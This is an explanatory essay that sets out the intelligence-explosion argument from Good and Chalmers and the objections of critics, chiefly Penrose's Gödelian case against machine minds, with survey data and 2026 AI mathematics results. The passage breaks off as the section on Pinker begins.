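# Critics of the intelligence-explosion thesis: Penrose, Pinker, Hawkins, Lanier and others

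## The argument for an intelligence explosion and its critics

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) builds a better one, and does so faster than the last. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research and engineering that produce better AI, would drive the process. If it went on long enough, it would lead to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People often call this process "the singularity", but that term refers more loosely to a time when technological change becomes too fast to foresee or control, which could happen without any machine designing its own successor.

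The idea of an intelligence explosion is nearly as old as the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control. Its well-known opponents include the physicist Roger Penrose, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore, whose law about the steady doubling of transistors on a chip is often cited by proponents. Some opponents think that no computer could do what a mind does, while others expect machines more intelligent than people and reject only the claim that this would lead to runaway growth in intelligence.

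### Good's argument

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Taken apart, it has five steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
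4. Those machines could do the same in their turn, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Good wrote that the explosion in step 4 would "unquestionably" follow, but this requires another premise, because a machine that is better than people at design may still be unable to design something better than itself. The usual argument is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so anything better than people at design can design a better one. But Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, while its builders would be a large community drawing on decades of earlier work. A machine could outdo every member of that community individually and still not outdo all of them together.

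Good also had to explain why anyone would build a machine more intelligent than a human. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was little point in building one as intelligent as a man, since reproduction was a cheaper way to get the same intelligence. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build the human equivalent, Good argued, twice the money would probably buy ultraintelligence, though the factor of two was a guess.

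Quotations from the paper often omit a condition and a prediction. Good said the machine would be the "last invention" provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. The failed prediction does not refute the argument, because none of the five steps specifies how soon the first machine arrives or how long each generation takes to produce the next.

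### Chalmers's restatement

Good's five steps begin with the ultraintelligent machine already in existence. The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the road to it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

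1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system from using an ability it has, such as a war, an energy shortage, a ban, or lack of interest.

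Chalmers offered two arguments for the premise that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a physical machine, people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster.

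The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people get to AI. If they get there by programming or machine learning, they can probably produce something better by improving the program or extending the training. Simulating a brain is different, because past a certain point a more exact copy is not more intelligent. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, and nobody knows how to extend that method to produce greater intelligence either.

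The argument depends mostly on its last premise, and within it on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine is 10% more able than its maker. After 49 generations, ability has risen more than a hundredfold. Now suppose that the first gain is 10%, but each later gain is half the one before it: 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than the one that built it, yet the total improvement never reaches 22%. Good's steps hold in both cases, but only the first case leads to an explosion.

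Chalmers considered diminishing returns of this kind the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the proportionality thesis plausible because small differences in human ability seem to make large differences in what people design. Turing's work, for example, led to the computer, while an average person's leads to nothing comparable. The example is suggestive but not much more, because Turing built on several decades of earlier mathematics, and comparing two people cannot show what happens at the thirtieth generation of machines.

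The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. For almost any measure on which it works, there is a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure, on which it fails. Chalmers answered this in part by restating the argument without intelligence. It needs only some capacity *G* such that people can build systems with more *G* than they have themselves, and such that more *G* brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems with *G*. Programming ability is a candidate. If *G* explodes, so does any other capacity *H* that rises with it. This version leaves open whether the things people care about, such as science or statecraft, rise with programming ability.

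Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence. Suppose that designers of human ability take two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but not obviously within the first ten or twenty doublings.

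On balance, Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion was a serious possibility. He expected that if anything prevented it, the most likely cause would be people, or the machines themselves, choosing not to continue. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than half.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good's feedback loop shares the name "singularity" with two other ideas, and objections to one often miss the others.

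The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wide use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His central claim was that once such minds exist, nobody can use present-day models of the world to predict what comes next. Like Good, Vinge expected the new minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales, but his claim about the limits of human forecasting would hold even if the first superhuman mind never built a second. The singularity also does not require a computer that thinks. In 2008 Vinge listed five routes to it, including drugs or surgery that improve the brain, closer links between people and computers, and the internet as a whole becoming in effect a superhuman being.

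In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology grows exponentially and that the rate of exponential growth is itself rising. He has put human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045. These predictions are hard to reconcile with Vinge's horizon, since anyone who dates and describes what lies ahead is claiming to see past it. Kurzweil's claim also differs from Good's, because he extends a trend from the history of technology, most of it made by people, whereas Good's argument uses no trend and concerns what happens once machines take over the designing.

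The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, for example, treated the singularity in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) as the logical conclusion of exponential growth, and called the story wrong. That is a fair objection to Kurzweil, but it mostly doesn't apply to Good's argument. Supporters also mix the two ideas. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, but he described it as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point, which is Kurzweil's picture and not an intelligence explosion.

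### The links in the chain

For Good's loop to run all the way to superintelligence, six things have to be true:

1. A machine can match the human mind.
2. Ability can rise well past the human level.
3. The machine can learn what it needs to know fast enough.
4. Machines can improve software.
5. Each advance does not make the next one too hard.
6. Growth does not soon meet a ceiling.

A few of these requirements are weaker than they look. If Chalmers's version of the argument is right, a machine has to match people only in the abilities that AI research calls for, so one that lacked humour or consciousness could still start the loop. Chalmers even allowed that the loop might start from a system well below the human level overall, if it could improve itself.

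How a link fails also matters. If no machine can ever match the mind in the relevant respects, there is no explosion. If each advance makes the next one harder, the outcome depends on how much harder, as the arithmetic above shows, and may be anything from a brief spurt to a slower climb. A ceiling might stop the process just above the human level or far above it. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit.

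Whether an intelligence explosion would be dangerous is a separate question. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and only then added the proviso that the machine be docile. Chalmers listed the end of disease and poverty among the possible results of an explosion, along with the end of the human race. An explosion could turn out well, so an objection to the danger is not an objection to the explosion itself. AI could also do great harm without an explosion, so doubting that one will happen is not in itself a reason to feel safe.

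### The critics

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published *The Singularity*, a special report that included the opinions of ten scientists and technologists. It is the source of the most quoted statements by three of the critics. Asked when the singularity would occur, Pinker answered "Never, ever", explaining that there is no reason to believe in a coming singularity and that being able to picture a future does not make it likely. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer maker Palm and then Numenta, a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex, also said that the singularity would never happen, if the word means machines designing machines in rapid succession. But he fully expected machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps quite soon. Moore doubted that the singularity would happen, at least for a long time, but admitted that he did not know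 why he thought so. He also observed that human beings have fingers as well as intellects.

The other seven had more mixed views. *The Singularity* (2008), a blog post on the special report, counted only three of the ten as expecting a singularity within 70 years. They were John Casti, who builds computer models of human systems, and the entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman. The tally is only a rough guide because the ten had different things in mind. Fruchterman thought a major shift in the rate of technological change was plausible, which is a much weaker claim than Good's. The investor Esther Dyson was interested in a singularity from biology. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries, but ChatGPT and other recent systems have since moved him a long way towards expecting dramatic change soon.

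A companion chart in the same issue sorted well-known people by how strongly they believed in a singularity. It listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the "true believers" who expected one within 30 years, but also correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. In 2017 the magazine asked a new group when computers would equal the human brain, and the answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years", as Crowder (2017) reported.

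The remaining five critics made their cases elsewhere. Penrose argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that no computation can reproduce human understanding. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked thinkers he called "cybernetic totalists" in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*, accusing them of believing, as Marxists had, in a predestined future. John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms (programs that search for solutions by variation and selection), spoke as a sceptic at a symposium that Hofstadter organised at Stanford in 2000. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in 2011. Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, published *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* in 2012.

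| Critic | Field | Main statement | Link denied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roger Penrose | Mathematical physics | *Shadows of the Mind*, 1994 | A machine can match the mind | Impossible for any computer |
| Steven Pinker | Cognitive psychology | Answer to IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | Ability can rise well past the human level | Unlikely, despite "Never, ever" |
| Jeff Hawkins | Computing and neuroscience | Answer to IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | The machine can learn fast enough | Impossible as a runaway; superhuman machines likely |
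| Jaron Lanier | Computer science | *One Half a Manifesto*, 2000 | Machines can improve software | Unlikely, and not inevitable |
| John Holland | Complex systems | Stanford symposium, 2000 | Machines can improve software | Far off |
| Paul Allen | Software business | *The Singularity Isn't Near*, 2011 | Each advance does not make the next too hard | Far off |
| Theodore Modis | Physics and forecasting | *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, 2012 | Growth does not soon meet a ceiling | Impossible |
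| Gordon Moore | Semiconductors | Answer to IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | A machine can match the whole human being; Moore also held that no exponential lasts forever | Unlikely, at least for a long time |

The "never, ever" in Pinker's row suggests impossibility, which is a stronger claim than his reasoning supports. His reason shows only that nobody has supplied grounds for expecting a singularity, and new grounds could turn up. Holland and Allen's forecast that it is "far off" could likewise be proved wrong by later events. Penrose and Modis have a harder case to make, because they need an argument that holds whatever engineers achieve.

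### What AI researchers thought

All eight critics are famous, but only some of them worked on AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed specialists about the intelligence explosion in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, published in 2017. They wrote to researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 and asked how likely a narrow argument was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

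| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument more likely wrong than right, and 29% thought it more likely right. The critics therefore had substantial support, but they did not represent a consensus. The question asked respondents to imagine that AI already did nearly all the research, so it did not test Penrose's objection. It measured opinion about the later steps in the argument, where the dispute is over diminishing returns and limits. Grace's group repeated the question in 2023 with a much larger sample and found the field still divided, with a small majority rating the argument's chance of being right as about even or better. Both surveys are now dated, because the respondents had seen very little AI research done by AI.

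As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from around 1% early in the year. People still supervise that work, so recursive self-improvement has only partly begun.

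## Penrose on whether a computer can do all that a mind does

The argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the claim that a machine can match the human mind. Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician who shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on black holes, denies that any machine that works by computation can do this. Many philosophers think that a computer could behave just like a person and yet feel nothing, but a lack of feeling would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Penrose goes further and holds that no computer could even imitate everything a brain does. He bases this on a theorem of mathematical logic, and he proposes a new physics of the brain to explain how people escape the limit that the theorem sets for computers.

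### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, stated precisely enough for a computer to check whether a proof follows them. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about arithmetic.

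Gödel's method was to give every formula and every proof in the system a code number, so that statements about numbers could double as statements about proofs. For any such system F, this makes it possible to write down a statement about numbers, G(F), that amounts to the claim "F contains no proof of G(F)". Logicians call it the Gödel sentence of F. The reasoning then runs:

1. Suppose that F proves G(F).
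2. Then a proof of G(F) exists, and F has enough arithmetic to check it, so F also proves that G(F) has a proof.
3. But G(F) amounts to the claim that it has no proof, so F has proved a contradiction.
4. So if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F).
5. That is just what G(F) claims, so G(F) is true.

The later dispute is mostly about the "if" in step 4. F can prove the statement "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G(F), which step 4 rules out. So a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. Anyone who wants to assert G(F) outright must therefore learn that F is consistent from somewhere other than F.

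A Gödel sentence is a claim that every whole number has some property that a computer could check one number at a time. Logicians call such claims Π₁ sentences. Other examples are Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the claim that a particular program will run forever. The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman (1995) explained in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic never proves a false Π₁ sentence. If it did prove one, some number would be a counterexample, and the system could check that number and so contradict itself.

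### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that a machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so a person could write them all down as axioms and rules. Every statement the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of some formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that the sentence is true, so the person is not that machine.

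Adding the missing sentence to the machine makes a different machine, with its own Gödel sentence. Even if an engineer automated the repair so that the machine kept adding Gödel sentences without end, some finite rule would have to generate them, and the system that includes this rule would have a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanism first names a definite machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

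Alan Turing had already objected that such a victory is over only one machine at a time, and that there may always be a cleverer one. Lucas answered that the question was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. His conclusion is therefore much narrower than it first sounds. He allowed that engineers might build a machine to reproduce any given piece of mental behaviour, and to do it better than people. He also admitted that the question the machine fails on is niggling and even trivial. A machine that outdid every scientist and engineer, and failed only to prove its own Gödel sentence, would be consistent with everything Lucas concluded.

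The failure probably does not separate machines from people, either. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Other people can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and nobody infers from this that he has a lesser kind of mind.

### Penrose's first argument

Penrose met Gödel's theorem in a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953, while a graduate student in geometry with views close to what people now call strong AI. The theorem changed Penrose's mind. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) Penrose gave a version of Lucas's argument, and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) defended it at length. It concerns the methods of mathematicians as a community, not the private thoughts of any one of them:

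1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the methods by which mathematicians reach certain truth.
2. Mathematicians see that their methods are sound, so they see that F is sound.
3. A sound system is consistent, so they see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F).
5. So mathematicians have reached a certain truth that F misses, which contradicts the first step.

Step 2 is the weak one, because trusting one's own methods is different from seeing that a particular system F is sound, even if F describes those methods. Penrose saw this gap and concluded only that mathematicians do not use a *knowably sound* algorithm to establish truth. In a reply to nine critics, Penrose (1996) noted that none of them had disputed this conclusion. They had little reason to, since it leaves open that mathematicians follow a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

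The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this objection to Lucas in 1967. Writing down a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system well, and the system behind human arithmetic might be too complicated for anyone to understand. Hilary Putnam had raised the related problem of consistency in conversation with Lucas before the 1961 paper was published. Nobody can see that a system's Gödel sentence is true without establishing that the system is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas replied to Benacerraf that other mathematicians and computers could help to work out the sentence. This addresses the difficulty of writing the sentence down, but does not show that anyone would know it to be true.

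David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, asked what people should expect if their reasoning were a sound formal system. They should be able to prove that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but they should be unable to prove that the system is consistent. That is ordinary for a system about as complicated as a brain, and nothing in our experience of doing mathematics contradicts it.

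In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine, or some problems about whole-number equations are beyond what any human proof could ever settle. The philosopher Peter Koellner, in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), stressed that Lucas and Penrose claim much more, since they assert the first alternative outright.

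### Could mathematicians follow rules they cannot vouch for?

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose answered that this possibility is logically open but far-fetched. He argued that if F consists of axioms and rules, mathematicians must accept each one, because they would never rely on a rule they found fundamentally dubious. And if they accept all the parts, they accept F.

This would be a good answer if F's rules were as easy to inspect as those in a logic textbook. Chalmers pointed out that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, which takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but a single "rule" may then be as complicated as the original program. People could not tell by inspecting such a rule that it is valid, but they would not find it dubious either, because they are not aware of using it. Chalmers's example in 1995 was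 neural networks, which are a better example today because the strongest AI systems are neural networks whose developers cannot identify the rules by which they reason.

Penrose also argued that evolution could hardly have selected such an opaque algorithm, because our ancestors gained nothing from reasoning correctly about the foundations of set theory. He thought it more likely that evolution favoured a general ability to understand, which turned out to work for mathematics too. That is plausible, but it does not show that this ability is beyond computation. An algorithm could also provide a general ability to learn and reason that was useful on the savannah and applies to mathematics.

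Penrose gave a similar reply about AI. He argued that even if people cannot understand the finished program, they can understand the procedures that produce it, or there would be no point in trying to do AI. A mathematician could then, in principle, work out the formal system to which those procedures lead. That may be true, but knowing how engineers trained a network does not establish that everything the network outputs with certainty is true, or even consistent.

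### Feferman's corrections

Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible. But the book's logic was careless. Penrose confused consistency with a stronger property, omega-consistency, and wrongly treated the claim that a system is omega-consistent as a Π₁ sentence. Penrose also credited a result of Gödel's to another logician, J. Barkley Rosser.

One of the errors shows why the difference between consistency and soundness matters. Penrose wrote that if F is consistent, it stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added as a new axiom. A counterexample starts with ordinary arithmetic and adds the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, the resulting system is consistent, although it contains a falsehood. Its Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that the new system is consistent. If the new system is consistent,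 then so is the arithmetic inside it, which contradicts the false axiom. A consistent system can therefore prove a falsehood about itself, and adding a true sentence to it can make it inconsistent.

Feferman did not think the errors alone refuted Penrose's argument. The argument needs only the first half of Gödel's first theorem and the fact that consistent systems prove no false Π₁ sentences. Penrose accepted the corrections and made them in later printings of the book.

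### "I am F"

Penrose's more interesting argument is near the end of the third chapter of *Shadows of the Mind*, where most reviewers missed it. He tries to avoid step 2 of the first argument, which requires someone to inspect F and find it sound. Instead, he derives the soundness of F from the supposition "I am F", which is short for "F captures every method of proof open to human mathematicians".

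1. A mathematician supposes "I am F".
2. The mathematician's methods are sound, so on this supposition F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the same supposition the extra axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the mathematician sees that, on the supposition, G(F′) is true.
5. But F′ has all the mathematician's methods and the supposition as well, so F′ ought to be able to reach the same conclusion.
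6. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
7. So the supposition is false, and the same reasoning works for any other system in place of F.

Chalmers thought this argument lacked the obvious flaws of the earlier versions, and took it to show at least that nobody could *know* that they were F. That would already be awkward for AI, because nobody could then discover by experiment which system they are. Penrose replied that the argument needs only the supposition that one is F, and so shows that nobody is F, whether they know it or not.

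Chalmers's objection, which owes a good deal to the logician Daryl McCullough, is that the contradiction comes from somewhere else. Step 2 assumes that mathematicians know for certain that they are sound. Chalmers showed that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any help from F. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where belief means complete certainty, and suppose that a reasoner meets four conditions:

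1. If it can assert A, it can assert B(A).
2. It knows that it draws simple inferences: if it believes A, and believes that A implies C, then it believes C.
3. It knows that if it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
4. It asserts that it does not believe any contradiction.

A reasoner that knows arithmetic can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". It can then reason, "If I believed G, I would believe that I believe it, by the third condition. I would also believe that I do not believe it, because G is equivalent to that. I would then believe a contradiction, but I do not believe any contradiction, so I do not believe G." This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner has asserted G. By the first condition, it must now also assert that it believes G, which contradicts its conclusion.

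This derivation does not depend on any premise about computers, so it would apply equally to an immaterial soul that knew arithmetic. Chalmers concluded that the assumption to give up is that people can be certain of their own soundness. They may well be sound, but they cannot be certain of it in the way Penrose needs.

Penrose replied that self-trust is harmless if one restricts what it covers. For example, a reasoner might make pronouncements only about Π₁ sentences, and declare one true exactly when it is true. No computer could do this, but the idea is coherent. The reasoner can privately trust its own pronouncements without contradiction, because "I do not believe G" is not a Π₁ sentence for such a reasoner, so it never has to pronounce on that sentence. Set theorists avoid paradox similarly, by reasoning about sets of sets but not the set of all sets.

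This answers Chalmers's derivation for the pronouncements, but it is less help to Penrose's argument as a whole. "I am F" and "my methods are sound" are not Π₁ sentences as they stand, so they belong to the private thinking behind the pronouncements. Penrose's argument works only if that thinking is as certain as a proof, and in that case Chalmers's derivation applies to it.

 

Later logicians have tried to state the argument precisely enough to test it. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) found that it needs notions of truth and provability that apply to all sentences, including those about truth and provability. In a natural system that Koellner built with such notions, Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither of Gödel's two alternatives can be proved or refuted. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* similarly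 concludes that no consistent theory captures the argument in a straightforward way. Penrose's general strategy can work in a specially designed theory, but only by exploiting a pathological feature of that theory. So the argument fails as a proof, though the mind could still be non-computational for some other reason.

### Mistakes and ideal mathematicians

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem because the theorem applies only to consistent systems, and mathematicians who accept faulty proofs may not be consistent. His example was Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

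Penrose answered that such errors are correctable, and that the argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. Penrose added that anyone who thinks mathematical reasoning is unsound even in principle is attacking the basis of science. That is reasonable, but it means the argument is about an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and corrects every slip. Penrose granted that it might seem "not unreasonable" that actual mathematicians could be computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but was puzzled about how they could then get anywhere near that ideal. The concession matters more than the puzzle for an intelligence explosion, because a machine would only have to match actual researchers.

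The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that everything a person says and writes in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose replied that a table of answers to every conceivable question would be exponentially larger than the brain it imitates, and that whoever filled in the answers would need understanding to get them right. This is a fair objection to such a table, but it shifts the dispute to what programs of a practical size can do, which Gödel's theorem does not settle.

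### Orchestrated objective reduction

If the brain does something that no computer can do, then some physical process in it must be beyond computation. Penrose looks for this process in the least settled part of quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. The combination evolves smoothly until someone makes a measurement, and then a single outcome appears. Physicists disagree about how this happens. In Penrose's proposal, *objective reduction*, gravity does it, with no need for an observer. An object in two places at once would bend space and time in two ways at once, and this arrangement is unstable. It lasts for roughly

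t ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The larger the mass, the sooner the superposition collapses.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, suggested that this could matter in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move material around. In the joint theory, *orchestrated objective reduction*, the proteins in many microtubules enter a superposition together, and its collapse changes the strength of connections among thousands of neurons. Penrose placed the non-computable step in the selection of one of the possible states, not in the timing of the collapse.

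No theory of that selection exists yet, and Penrose said the reasons for expecting it to be non-computable were far from conclusive. Gödel's method also works on a computer with an extra device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, and on computers with still stronger devices. So if Penrose's argument shows that the mind is not a computer, it also shows that the mind is not one of these stronger machines either. Penrose accepted this and inferred that the missing physics must be stranger than all of them, but a critic could as easily infer that the argument proves too much.

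The best-known physical objection is that the brain is too warm and wet for superpositions to last, because contact with the surroundings destroys them, a process physicists call decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that superpositions would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds in microtubules and about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in firing neurons. Thought takes from a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so even the superpositions in microtubules would last only about a ten-billionth as long as the fastest thought.

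Scott Hagan, Jack Tuszyński and Hameroff replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. He had put the two states 24 nanometres apart, while the theory requires a much smaller separation. Their own estimate was about ten million times longer than his, but still far short of the 25 milliseconds that the theory uses. They suggested that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules might make up the difference by shielding them. Penrose had already conceded in the 1996 reply that keeping superpositions going in microtubules and passing them from one neuron to the next was a fundamental problem.

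Recent experiments have sustained interest in the theory without testing its central claim. In 2024 the neuroscientist Mike Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the animals took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The result inspired headlines such as Decisive Liberty's *Quantum Proof Your Soul Isn’t Code*. The finding is some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, but the drug could work through ordinary chemistry, and the researchers did not look for superpositions, gravitational collapse or anything non-computable.

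Even a successful test would leave a gap in Penrose's argument. Chalmers asked why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to consciousness any more than computations do. A quantum effect also need not be beyond computation, since ordinary computers can simulate standard quantum mechanics, even if slowly.

### AI mathematics in 2026

Penrose said that computers must fall short in mathematics, so recent AI results in the field are directly relevant to his argument. In 2026 AI produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In November, a proof found with AI established the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be matched to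 the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step against fixed rules.

None of this refutes the argument from Gödel. Penrose never denied that a computer could prove hard theorems. Lean is a formal system, so a formal system can prove anything that has been proved in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, the class of sentence that Penrose's argument is about, but it is not the Gödel sentence of the machine that helped to prove it.

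If people do have a power that computers lack, as Penrose argues, mathematicians seldom need it. Feferman noted that most everyday mathematics fits into fairly weak formal systems, and that all the mathematics used in science apparently fits into one that is logically no stronger than ordinary arithmetic.

Penrose's more practical expectations have held up less well. *Shadows of the Mind* contains an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician slightly better than any human. Penrose wrote in 1996 that no computer-controlled robot could manage such easy, intelligent-sounding conversation, and that sensitive enough questioning would in most cases expose a computer without genuine understanding. Chatbots now converse like that every day. Penrose also used the dialogue as a proof by contradiction. He assumed that AI methods could produce an intelligent mathematical robot, derived an absurdity,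 and rejected the assumption. That assumption looks much less absurd now that AI settles problems that defeated the best human mathematicians.

Feferman had a different reason for thinking that machines could not share in mathematical thought. He held that mathematicians find proofs by insight and inspiration, for which there are no general rules, rather than by searching mechanically through all possible proofs. This describes human work well, but it was never a good reason to expect machines to fail. Today's systems do not search through all possible proofs either, and nobody gave them a general rule for finding one.

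A defender of Penrose can say that the machines still do not understand what they prove. Penrose seems to hold this view of current AI. In an interview, he calls AI systems "simple statistical machines" that only perform calculations, according to a machine-made summary stored on the website TubeGraph by July 2025. He again places consciousness beyond computable physics in a 2024 talk, given before the proofs. The Foundational Questions Institute posted the talk in November 2026 as *Are Quantum & Consciousness Connected?*

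The proofs cannot settle whether a machine understands or is conscious. A Lean proof shows only that a theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what found it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, without relying on Gödel, that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Seth may be right, but the proofs would be valid either way.

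### Does an explosion need more than performance?

If Penrose is right, no computer can strictly meet Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because people would always be better at one intellectual activity, seeing the truth of certain Gödel sentences. But the feedback loop requires only the abilities used in AI research, where engineers write code, run experiments and keep what works. Asserting one's own Gödel sentence is not normally among those abilities.

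Gödel's work does apply to self-improvement in one case. Suppose a machine will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents that proof if the successor reasons by the same system, so the machine can prove soundness only for successors with weaker systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this obstacle in 2013. It is a problem for anyone who wants guarantees about what a self-improving machine will become. It would not stop a machine that tests its successors instead of proving things about them, which is how people develop AI now.

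Penrose says little about the singularity in his published argument. In his 1996 reply, he mentions the "optimistic" school of AI, which expected robots to exceed all human mental abilities fairly soon, but only to refute an assumption he takes from it. He argues that the first such machine is impossible, so he has no need to ask how fast later ones would follow.

Good's argument could also survive even if Penrose is right about everything. Penrose attributes understanding to a physical process in the brain, not to an immaterial soul, and people might learn to build a device that uses the same process. Good's argument could still apply to that device because it was about machines, even if the device would not be a computer in the ordinary sense.

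## Pinker on whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who studies language and the mind, argues in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that thinking is a form of computation, and he does not share Penrose's doubts about computers. His essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* calls AI "an existence proof of one of the great ideas in human history". Pinker objects to the claim that machines will go from matching people to far surpassing them. He thinks intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could keep gaining.

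### Intelligence as a set of mechanisms

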